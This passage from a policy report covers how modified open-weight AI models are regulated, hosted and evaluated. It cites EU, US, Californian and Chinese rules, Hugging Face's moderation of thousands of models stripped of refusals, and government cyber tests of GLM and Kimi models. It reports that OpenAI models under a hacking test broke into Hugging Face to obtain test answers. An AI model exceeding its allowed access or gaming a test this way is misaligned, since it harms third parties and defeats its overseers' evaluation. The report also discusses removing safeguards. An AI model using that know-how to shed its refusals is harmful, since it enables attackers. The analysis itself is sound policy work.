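The AI Office, which handles enforcement for the Commission, prefers to start by holding technical discussions with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some procedures were still unsettled in October. A draft described in Rijo's (2026) *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* would let various investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

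Because older models get extra time, a company that substantially retrains a model from early 2025 could owe documentation immediately, while the original developer has until August 2027 to produce its own. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by five compliance professionals, lists this among the points that businesses find unclear.

### Whether compute is the right test

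The threshold's main advantage is that it is easy to apply. A modifier usually knows how many chips they rented and for how long, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A small firm that adapts a model for its own trade can work out in a few minutes, without legal or scientific help, that it is not a provider.

The high threshold also keeps the number of regulated modifiers manageable. The NICT researchers found 3,353 derivatives of one 8-billion-parameter model. If each one made its author a provider, the AI Office would receive thousands of documents about customer-service chatbots and role-play, and many modifiers would probably stop publishing or ignore the rule. The European Commission says in its public Q&A on the guidelines that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

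Basing the threshold on the original model's compute treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. But it also lets people who modify the most powerful models use the most compute before they reach the threshold. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a modifier can use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without reaching it, which is more than four times the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

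The more serious objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen data set can add a hazardous skill, and removing safeguards changes which requests a model refuses and takes almost no computation. Endal and colleagues make this point, and add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the original model's compute without the developer's help. The Commission could respond that the one-third threshold is only an indication and that a smaller change can still be significant. But its published answers describe crossing the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so a small firm could understandably treat it as the whole rule.

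Stripping a model of its safeguards doesn't seem to count as a significant change on the present wording, though the point is arguable. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and stripping leaves a model's capabilities about the same. The Commission also refuses to let safeguards affect a model's classification, which suggests that removing them wouldn't affect it either. The opposing argument is that stripping a model with systemic risk makes it much more likely to help an attacker, which looks like a change in systemic risk.

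Endal and colleagues describe a proposal by the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would ask whether the modification substantially changed the model's risk profile or behaviour. They count fine-tuning, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, altering parameters to defeat safeguards, and changing the architecture as substantial changes. They treat changes to instructions or to the documents a model can consult as minor in most cases. This test would cover models stripped of their safeguards, but if applied literally, it would also classify anyone who fine-tuned a model to write product descriptions in Portuguese as a provider.

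Several narrower tests are possible:

- A capability test would apply when a derivative does better than its parent at dangerous tasks. This is closest to the thing regulators care about, but a modifier would have to test the model to find out whether they had to test it. A cheap screening test would reduce the problem without removing it, and stripped models would usually pass.
- A purpose test would apply when someone deliberately trains a model on pathogen research or hacking exercises. The difficulty is that defensive and offensive security work use much of the same material, and people can lie about what they intended.
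- A safeguard test would apply when someone deliberately removes refusals. It is easy to apply to a model whose page advertises the removal. But it would cover thousands of small, old models that add little risk, and miss a capable specialist model that still refuses.

For the derivatives most likely to need attention, the purpose of the modification and the deliberate removal of safeguards are better triggers for legal responsibility than compute, because the modifier knows about both before publishing. Compute could remain a secondary trigger for very large retraining projects, whose effects the modifier may not foresee. Any such rule would still need to exempt derivatives of models below a minimum capability, or it would mostly produce paperwork for models small enough to run on a laptop.

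### The federal review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

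The order creates no licensing requirement and has no provisions on open weights, derivatives, or biological misuse. It also doesn't set the threshold at which a model is covered. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that narrow criteria, or developers who declined to take part, could leave gaps.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the framework, that only closed, proprietary American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would go through the review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models would be exempt. Xinhua added that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The White House had still not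 published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers.

If the reports are right, a modifier who publishes a fine-tuned open model has nothing to submit. Someone who fine-tuned the same model and sold access without releasing the weights could in theory have a closed model that qualifies for review. Whether the model is reviewed would then depend on how the modifier distributed it, even if its hacking ability was the same.

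MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this distinction between closed and open-weight models makes no sense. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is closed, and during a cybersecurity test it reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the same testing on that account.

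Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or by training another model on its answers. This is only partly convincing, since a company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. A better answer is that the order calls for the government to measure cyber capabilities. Removing a model's refusals afterwards doesn't make that measurement wrong, provided refusals didn't stop the testers.

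A practical argument also supports the exemption. Businesses use open models because they are cheap and adaptable, and a review with real consequences could delay or discourage a release. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But a voluntary test of a few highly capable models would not ban anything, and it could give thousands of modifiers a baseline they can't produce themselves.

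The order has one provision on the misuse of AI by anyone, including people who use derivatives. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This applies to a hacker who uses a stripped model but creates no duty for the person who stripped it.

### California, New York and the vetoed bill

New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. Neither is likely to apply to an ordinary modifier.

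California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation on the model. A modifier therefore doesn't become a frontier developer by making a small change to somebody else's frontier model. The fine-tune in the worked example would fall below the threshold by a factor of about 200 million.

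Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including a model's help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. SB 53 requires a large company to explain how it assesses its own model, but does not make the company responsible for derivatives made by other people.

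New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the original was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue, a threshold well above the revenue of a hobbyist or small company that fine-tunes an open model.

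Congress may override both laws. A bipartisan House draft would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also displace state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

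California came close to a much broader rule with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with duties of their own. A copy fine-tuned below that limit would have counted as a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software.

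Below that limit, the original developer would have remained responsible. Before releasing a covered model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives, including copies with their safeguards removed, posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

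SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning was three-tenths of the compute threshold for a covered model, which is close to the EU's one-third. For changes below the limit, the EU guidelines give the modifier no duty and leave the original developer's responsibility for the derivative unclear, whereas SB 1047 explicitly made the original developer responsible. That would have given companies a strong reason to do worst-case testing before releasing weights. It might equally have persuaded some of them not to release any, since they can't withdraw a released model or supervise the people who change it.

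In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is also the main objection to the EU threshold. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the vetoed bill's figure of 10^26 FLOP and omits its rule on derivatives.

### China's rules on public services

China mainly regulates services that the public uses. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China, and exclude development work that is not offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

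These duties don't depend on how much computation a modification used, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for a public chatbot has to meet them even if the training took an afternoon. In technical requirements issued in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee also told companies that build on a third party's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. A company could not meet that requirement with an unfiled stripped model from the internet.

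This reaches more derivatives than the EU rule, but the assessment has a different aim. The 2024 requirements list 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A derivative could pass without anyone measuring how much it would help a skilled attacker. Because the measures cover services, they probably don't apply to someone who only uploads modified weights for others to download.

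### Whether an injured person could sue a modifier

A modifier with no duty to assess misuse risk might still have to pay for harm that their model helped to cause. The EU guidelines don't apply to liability law. In the United States, someone hurt in an attack could sue for negligence, and would have to show that the modifier owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury.

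Courts can hold people responsible for others' crimes that they should have foreseen, so a criminal's choice to misuse a model doesn't automatically protect its maker. A modifier who removed a capable model's refusals and advertised it for writing malware would have trouble arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable, while one who published a medical summariser and weakened its refusals by accident would have a much better defence.

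Proving causation is probably the greater obstacle to holding a modifier responsible. Investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used, let alone which derivative. Even if they could, the modifier would use marginal risk as a defence, arguing that the attacker could have used the original model or one of the many similar copies instead.

A failure to test could help the injured person's case, but only if a reasonable modifier would have tested. Hardly anyone tests now, so common practice favours the modifier, though that could change if cheap screening tests became routine. Disclosing that nobody has assessed the model is honest and useful to other developers, but it wouldn't protect a stranger whom an attacker harms. A licence that disclaims all liability wouldn't bind the victim, who never agreed to it.

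American product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but it usually falls on businesses that sell products, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. A hobbyist who gives away a modified model is therefore unlikely to face such a claim.

EU law defines a modifier's responsibility more clearly. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would spare most hobbyists. But a company selling a modified model could have to compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost personal data if a court found the model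 defective. It is unclear whether a model would count as defective because it helped someone commit a crime.

A company that sells access to an offensive hacking model is a much more likely defendant than an anonymous hobbyist, because it has a name, revenue and customer records. The hobbyist may be impossible to identify and unable to pay, and the threat of a lawsuit will do little to deter someone in that position.

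## What hosting platforms and inference providers check

Even a hobbyist whom no court can identify needs somewhere to host a modified model for others to download, and that is usually Hugging Face. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face therefore seems well placed to check derivatives before anyone downloads them.

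Hugging Face scans files for malicious code, enforces a content policy and lets uploaders restrict who may download a model. None of this measures how much a model could help someone break into a network or make a pathogen, and there is no public sign that the company routinely tests for that.

| Check | What it can establish | Who decides | Hugging Face's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Whether a file could harm the computer that opens it | Software | Scans every file, again after each change |
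| Content policy | Whether an upload breaks the site's rules | Staff, often after a report | Can hide or remove models and suspend accounts |
| Restricted download | Who has the file | Usually the uploader | Off unless the uploader turns it on |
| Misuse assessment | How much the model could help someone cause serious harm | Specialists | No public sign of routine testing |

### Malware scans and download restrictions

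Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning* describes a scanner that checks every file and runs again whenever the owner changes something. The company's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists two more scans. One looks for harmful instructions in files stored in the pickle format, which can run code when opened. The other looks for passwords and access keys that an uploader has left in by accident. If a scan finds malware, the site warns users and advises the owner to delete the file.

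These scans protect the person who downloads the file. A model that can write malware passes them because its own file contains only weights. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, mentions that users can see "safety results" before they download a model, but those results concern malicious code, so a model stripped of its safeguards can still pass.

Hugging Face calls a model "gated" if users have to request access before they can download it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that the model's author has to turn gating on, and that the site approves every request automatically unless the author chooses to review them. With automatic approval, anyone who shares their contact details gets the file. An original developer can use gating to release a research model gradually. Gating does much less to control models whose refusals have been removed, because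 the person who removed the refusals also decides who gets access.

### The content policy

Two clauses of Hugging Face's policy come close to covering cyber misuse. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces both clauses in its record *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

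The rules against models designed for hacking and against generating malicious code are both difficult to apply to a model whose refusals have been removed. Whether someone designed a model for hacking depends on their purpose, and removing refusals doesn't establish that purpose, because it makes the model answer questions about sex and medicine as well as malware. Almost any good programming model can write malware if it complies, so a literal reading of the ban on generating malicious code would cover many ordinary models.

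These restrictions don't mention biology. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate beyond its listed categories as new risks appear, so it could still act against a model trained on pathogen research.

Before publishing, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The clause appears to be meant for users in Australia, and it doesn't cover hacking or biological weapons as such, but it is a precedent for asking modifiers to consider misuse before they upload. The policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by late October 2026, so Hugging Face wrote it more than a year before GLM-5.3 came out.

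When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access, according to its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. Staff also work with owners to fix problems. In one case, documented in *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member with the username no-mad flagged an app after a private report and offered to reinstate it once the owner had removed the offending images or added guardrails.

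Much of this depends on someone reporting a model. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes how users can do this, which opens a public discussion on the model's page. Reporting works reasonably well for images that upset the people who come across them, but someone who downloads a model because it is good at hacking has no reason to report it.

### Stripped models on the site in 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the AI news site Transformer. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

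The same person's other stripped models were still on Hugging Face in November. They included another version of GLM-5.3, which its maker says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, whose official weights had come out a week earlier. Other accounts advertised models for offensive cybersecurity. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said they tested it by having it produce working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Under the policy's wording, that model seems at least as clear a violation as the one Hugging Face removed. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

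Without an answer, outsiders can only guess at the rule. The removed version of GLM-5.3 and the surviving one from the same maker may have differed in little besides their names and access conditions. If the name made the difference, Hugging Face was judging the advertising. That makes some sense, because a model advertised for attacks attracts the people most likely to misuse it, and the advertisement is evidence of its maker's intent. But a modifier can comply by choosing a blander name, which leaves the model just as dangerous and makes it harder for researchers to find.

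Hugging Face has removed models inconsistently before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. For one removal, a co-founder cited the terms of separate software that the model depended on. A platform can use a licence as a convenient reason to remove a model, but GLM-5.3's MIT licence allows almost any modification.

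### Models that moved from one site to another

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would remove models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Payment processors had pressured it because people used many of these models to make sexual images without consent. Civitai gave uploaders little time before the removal. Its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

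More than 5,000 of the models deleted from Civitai were copied to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Two researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the archivists had moved perhaps a tenth of them within about two months. The copies had names such as "Test model", so a search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed what each one was.

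That website could match the copies to the originals because every file has a hash, a short string computed from its contents. Civitai had published the hashes, and the Zurich researchers had a list of them. Hugging Face could have used the same list to find exact copies automatically, and platforms could share such lists whenever one of them removes a dangerous model. The method fails if somebody changes the file, and redistributors routinely compress stripped language models, which gives them new hashes.

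Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. When reporters asked again, a spokesperson said its team was always working to identify such content and invited them to report it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that after the reporters sent the addresses of the models they had found, the company removed some, left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site generated fake nudes without users having to bypass a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

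Many of these were easy cases, since the policy forbids sexual content made without consent and some of the files had explicit names. If Hugging Face needed journalists to find them, it is unlikely to notice an undisclosed improvement in a language model's ability in virology.

### The case for making platforms check

Platforms still have advantages over everyone else who handles a derivative. They receive the model before the public does, and they can take it down, whereas the original developer can only request its removal. A regulator could also deal with a few platforms far more easily than with a thousand modifiers.

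The small number of platforms is of limited help because people who modify models can upload them elsewhere. Among the GitHub applications that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted, 43% mentioned a second registry, which specialises in models that run on personal computers, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The count didn't cover Chinese hosting platforms or private sites. A strict rule for one company would probably send some uploads to other sites, as Civitai's ban did.

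Copies also limit what removal can achieve. One of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, along with the 936 compressed models it had published there, and 10a Labs reports that copies remain in circulation. But because a few large redistributors publish so many of the copies, platforms would affect far more copies by acting against them than by acting against the same number of modifiers.

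Removing a model can still be worthwhile when copies survive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing models without them to everyone. Models as large as GLM-5.3 may also be easier to contain, because few hobbyists have the data-centre hardware to run a copy.

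The platform's early view of each upload is valuable only if it can learn something from the file. For hacking, automated testing is cheaper than the size of the site suggests. If every model on Hugging Face needed ten runs on AISI's simulated corporate network, at the $1.19 a run that AISI estimated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the bill would be:

3,000,000 models × 10 runs × $1.19 = $35.7 million

Most of those models would not need the test, because they are too small to carry out much of an attack or don't generate text. But the sum excludes staff costs, and some models cost much more per run. The total is still manageable for a business worth nearly $13 billion, though there is no equally cheap test for biology.

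Reviewing only stripped models would be easier still. At the peak in early 2026, people uploaded 1,077 of them in a month, including copies. If reviewers spent an hour on each model and worked 150 hours a month, about seven of them could check every upload for compliance with the policy. They couldn't do a proper misuse assessment in an hour, but they could decide which models needed one.

It is less clear whether Nvidia would want to pay for this once it owns Hugging Face. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the site's safety and "model evaluation", without explaining whether that includes misuse. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to models from every developer. It already contributes more open models to the site than anyone else, and it sells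 the chips people run them on. Its filing with the US securities regulator also lists government restrictions on open models as a risk to the platform, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). Alarming results from the platform's own checks would give governments a reason to impose such restrictions.

Even with good test results, a platform would have to decide how to handle models that are useful for both attack and defence. GitHub has for years had to decide this for hacking tools, which it allows. It assumes that people who post them mean well and restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. For AI tools that produce fake images and video, GitHub considers the context, including how someone configures and markets a project and what its documentation recommends. Hugging Face could review stripped models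 the same way. The makers who boasted of ransomware would probably fail, while a firm that offered the same model to security teams might pass.

Experts disagree about what should be allowed. The developer of a tool that automatically removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that doing so just turns a model into "an answering machine". Andy Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how the removal works, admitted to feeling "a bit torn".

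### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face has its own reason to value models that don't refuse. In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of its internal network. The attacker used a malicious data set to exploit two flaws in the software that processes data sets, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

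The security team wanted an AI model's help analyzing a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading closed models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

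Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and argued that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform.

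The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model they control. It is weaker evidence for hosting models with their safeguards removed, because the team used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it. Closed providers could also approve security teams in advance, so that their work in a real emergency doesn't trigger the filters. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised choosing and testing a model before an attack.

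The following week OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. Shen reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them.

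A platform that ran hacking tests would be doing the same kind of experiments as OpenAI, sometimes on models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, while also storing other people's files. It would need better isolation than OpenAI had, or it would have to send the models to an outside laboratory.

### What the law requires of a model host

Neither European nor American law on online intermediaries requires a host to find out what a model can do. Both developed around text, pictures and video, which a moderator can judge by looking at them.

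In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that users store on it, unless the service knows about the material and fails to act quickly. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads. A host must let people report illegal material and must tell uploaders why it removed their material. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts, an option that ConductAtlas notes in Hugging Face's policy.

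The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess wider risks. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to Nvidia. The site is probably below the threshold, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Act's count also includes people who visit without an account.

More basically, a stripped model is not usually illegal. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to criminalise intentionally distributing computer programs designed or adapted mainly for illegal hacking. A model advertised for attacks might conceivably qualify, but prosecutors would have to show that the weights count as a program and that the distributor intended a crime. A model that also writes ordinary software would be a poor test case.

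The rule about knowledge gives hosts a reason not to test models, because a host that discovers a model was built for crime has to act. If it never looks, it can truthfully say it didn't know. The Digital Services Act tries to reduce this problem by letting hosts investigate voluntarily without automatically losing their protection, but they may still prefer not to.

American law gives hosts even more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. The protection doesn't extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and courts haven't settled whether model weights count as such information.

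Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make users solely responsible for what they upload and allow the company to remove anything at its discretion. They also give an address for copyright complaints, since American law protects a host from copyright claims only if it responds to notices. Someone who finds their song on the site therefore has a legal procedure for getting it removed, while a software maker who finds a model trained to attack its product has to rely on the content policy.

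The EU's AI Act doesn't require the site hosting a model to assess its misuse risk, because the Act's duties fall on the model's provider.

### Companies that run models for customers

An inference provider can check for misuse in ways a hosting platform can't, because it has its customers' payment details and can usually see their requests and the model's answers. Hugging Face both hosts models and provides inference, since its terms cover services that run hosted models for customers. It could begin by testing the models it runs itself.

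Some inference providers sell access to stripped models. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that removed GLM-5.3's refusals and now sells access to the model for offensive cyber operations, red-teaming and tests of AI agents. The company doesn't offer the weights for download. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* describes another company, which sells access to 144 models. Many are familiar commercial products, but some are stripped models, one of which costs $0.20 per million input tokens. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used this company's service or a stripped model it had commissioned, including at least one imitation of a well-known criminal chatbot.

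Selling access to a model lets the company watch for misuse and stop it, which publishing the weights does not, but it also lets more people use the model. A copy of GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards and posted on a hosting platform is useful only to people with data-centre hardware, while anyone with a payment card can use the same model through a website. Which option is safer overall depends on whether the company checks its customers, and a company that advertises a model for never refusing has little commercial reason to turn people away.

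Some policymakers want computing companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal mainly covered customers who rent machines to train models. A rule for models with their safeguards removed would have to cover inference providers, which sell answers from finished models.

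For a hacking model, a useful check would cover more than the customer's name and address. Professional security testers already get written permission from a system's owner before attacking it, and a provider could ask to see that permission. For a model with specialist knowledge of pathogens, the provider could ask for proof that the customer works at an institution with biosafety approval. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers as well as the sequences they request. Anthropic used a stricter form of customer screening when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

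Checks like these would exclude some legitimate users, such as independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Criminals can also use stolen identities or buy access from an approved customer. The NCSC found in November that attackers were already using illegally resold access to closed models, whose providers generally watch for misuse. A provider would therefore have to monitor how people use the model as well as check them at sign-up.

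A company that rents out bare machines usually can't monitor requests to the models customers load onto them, and business customers with confidential data would object if it could. It can verify customers' identities but can't do much more. The case for expecting detailed checks is therefore strongest with companies that choose a model with its safeguards removed, run it on their own machines and sell access to it.

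### Duties a platform could take on now

The simplest useful step a platform could take without testing models itself is to require uploaders to name the model each derivative came from. Hugging Face already records these relationships, and 10a Labs could identify the original model for all but 777 of the 12,360 entries in its census (6.3%). Those 777 were mostly repackaged models with invented names. If an uploader leaves the field blank, the platform could compare the model's weights with those of popular models, since light fine-tuning usually leaves them very similar to the original's.

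The label should also record whether someone has deliberately removed the model's refusals. Hugging Face has a comparable tag for violent and sexual material, which triggers a warning before the page opens. Someone who modifies a model could lie, but a false answer on a required label would give the platform a clear reason to remove the model without judging anyone's intentions. That would be fairer than a rule that seems to punish candid model names.

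Platforms could also restrict downloads of stripped models made from highly capable originals. Current gating wouldn't be enough, because the uploader controls it and approval is automatic by default. The platform would have to approve users itself, or at least verify their identity. The restriction would also have to apply to every copy, or someone with access could republish the model without it. If models were reliably labeled with the models they derive from, the platform could apply the restriction to copies automatically. Small, old models could stay freely available, so most hobbyists would be unaffected.

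Another option is to review a model once enough people have downloaded it. This would concentrate effort on widely used models, and Hugging Face has said that it already gives its most-downloaded models fuller documentation. But the platform would have to count a whole family together. In an invented example, a platform reviews any model with 10,000 downloads. A stripped model and its 73 copies have 500 downloads each:

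74 versions × 500 downloads = 37,000 downloads

No single version reaches the limit, although the family as a whole is at almost four times the limit. Download counts are also a poor guide to severe misuse, because a capable attacker needs only one copy, and a model has already spread by the time it becomes popular. A specialist fine-tune of a leading model on pathogen research or hacking exercises should be reviewed before publication, even if few people are likely to want it.

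The platform could also notify the original developer automatically when someone publishes a specialist fine-tune of its model or a version with the safeguards removed. This would take almost no effort. Z.ai couldn't recall GLM-5.3 after such a notice, and its licence would give it little basis for a complaint. But it would learn how quickly people had removed its safeguards, and it could compare the new training data with the data its own testers used. If a derivative went beyond what they had tried, the developer could test it or warn the platform that the developer's published results no longer applied.

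## What governments and independent evaluators test

A platform or developer that suspects a derivative goes beyond anything already tested doesn't have to run the tests itself, because anyone with the skills can download an open-weight model and examine it. In 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan all tested open-weight models, as did the security firm Irregular and the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Almost all of them tested the original models, though Tech Against Terrorism included two stripped ones. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also made a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 for their study.

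### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, when Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service. The two institutes gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once and averaged about 15 steps in its other nine attempts. The most capable closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

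One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It does show that the model can complete the attack, and the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers deliberately included.

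The institutes also used ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome bugs on which CAISI and Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 scored 32%, with credit for partial progress, but never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 bugs.

Because the institutes tested the version that Moonshot hosted, they couldn't retrain it or remove its refusals. This probably made little difference to the hacking scores, since the safeguards didn't stop Kimi K3 from attempting the tasks. The hosting arrangement also limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Someone who trains Kimi K3 on hacking exercises can use these results as a baseline, but the derivative could be more capable than they indicate.

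### Three evaluators on GLM-5.3

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September. Its best-of-three ExploitBench score of 61.1% is equivalent to about 9.8 points out of 16.

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmark in October, with one attempt per task and up to 300 exchanges with the model in each. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 that the institute had recorded for GLM-5.2. Staff then read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran both GLM models again, adding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, for comparison.

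| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the third level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
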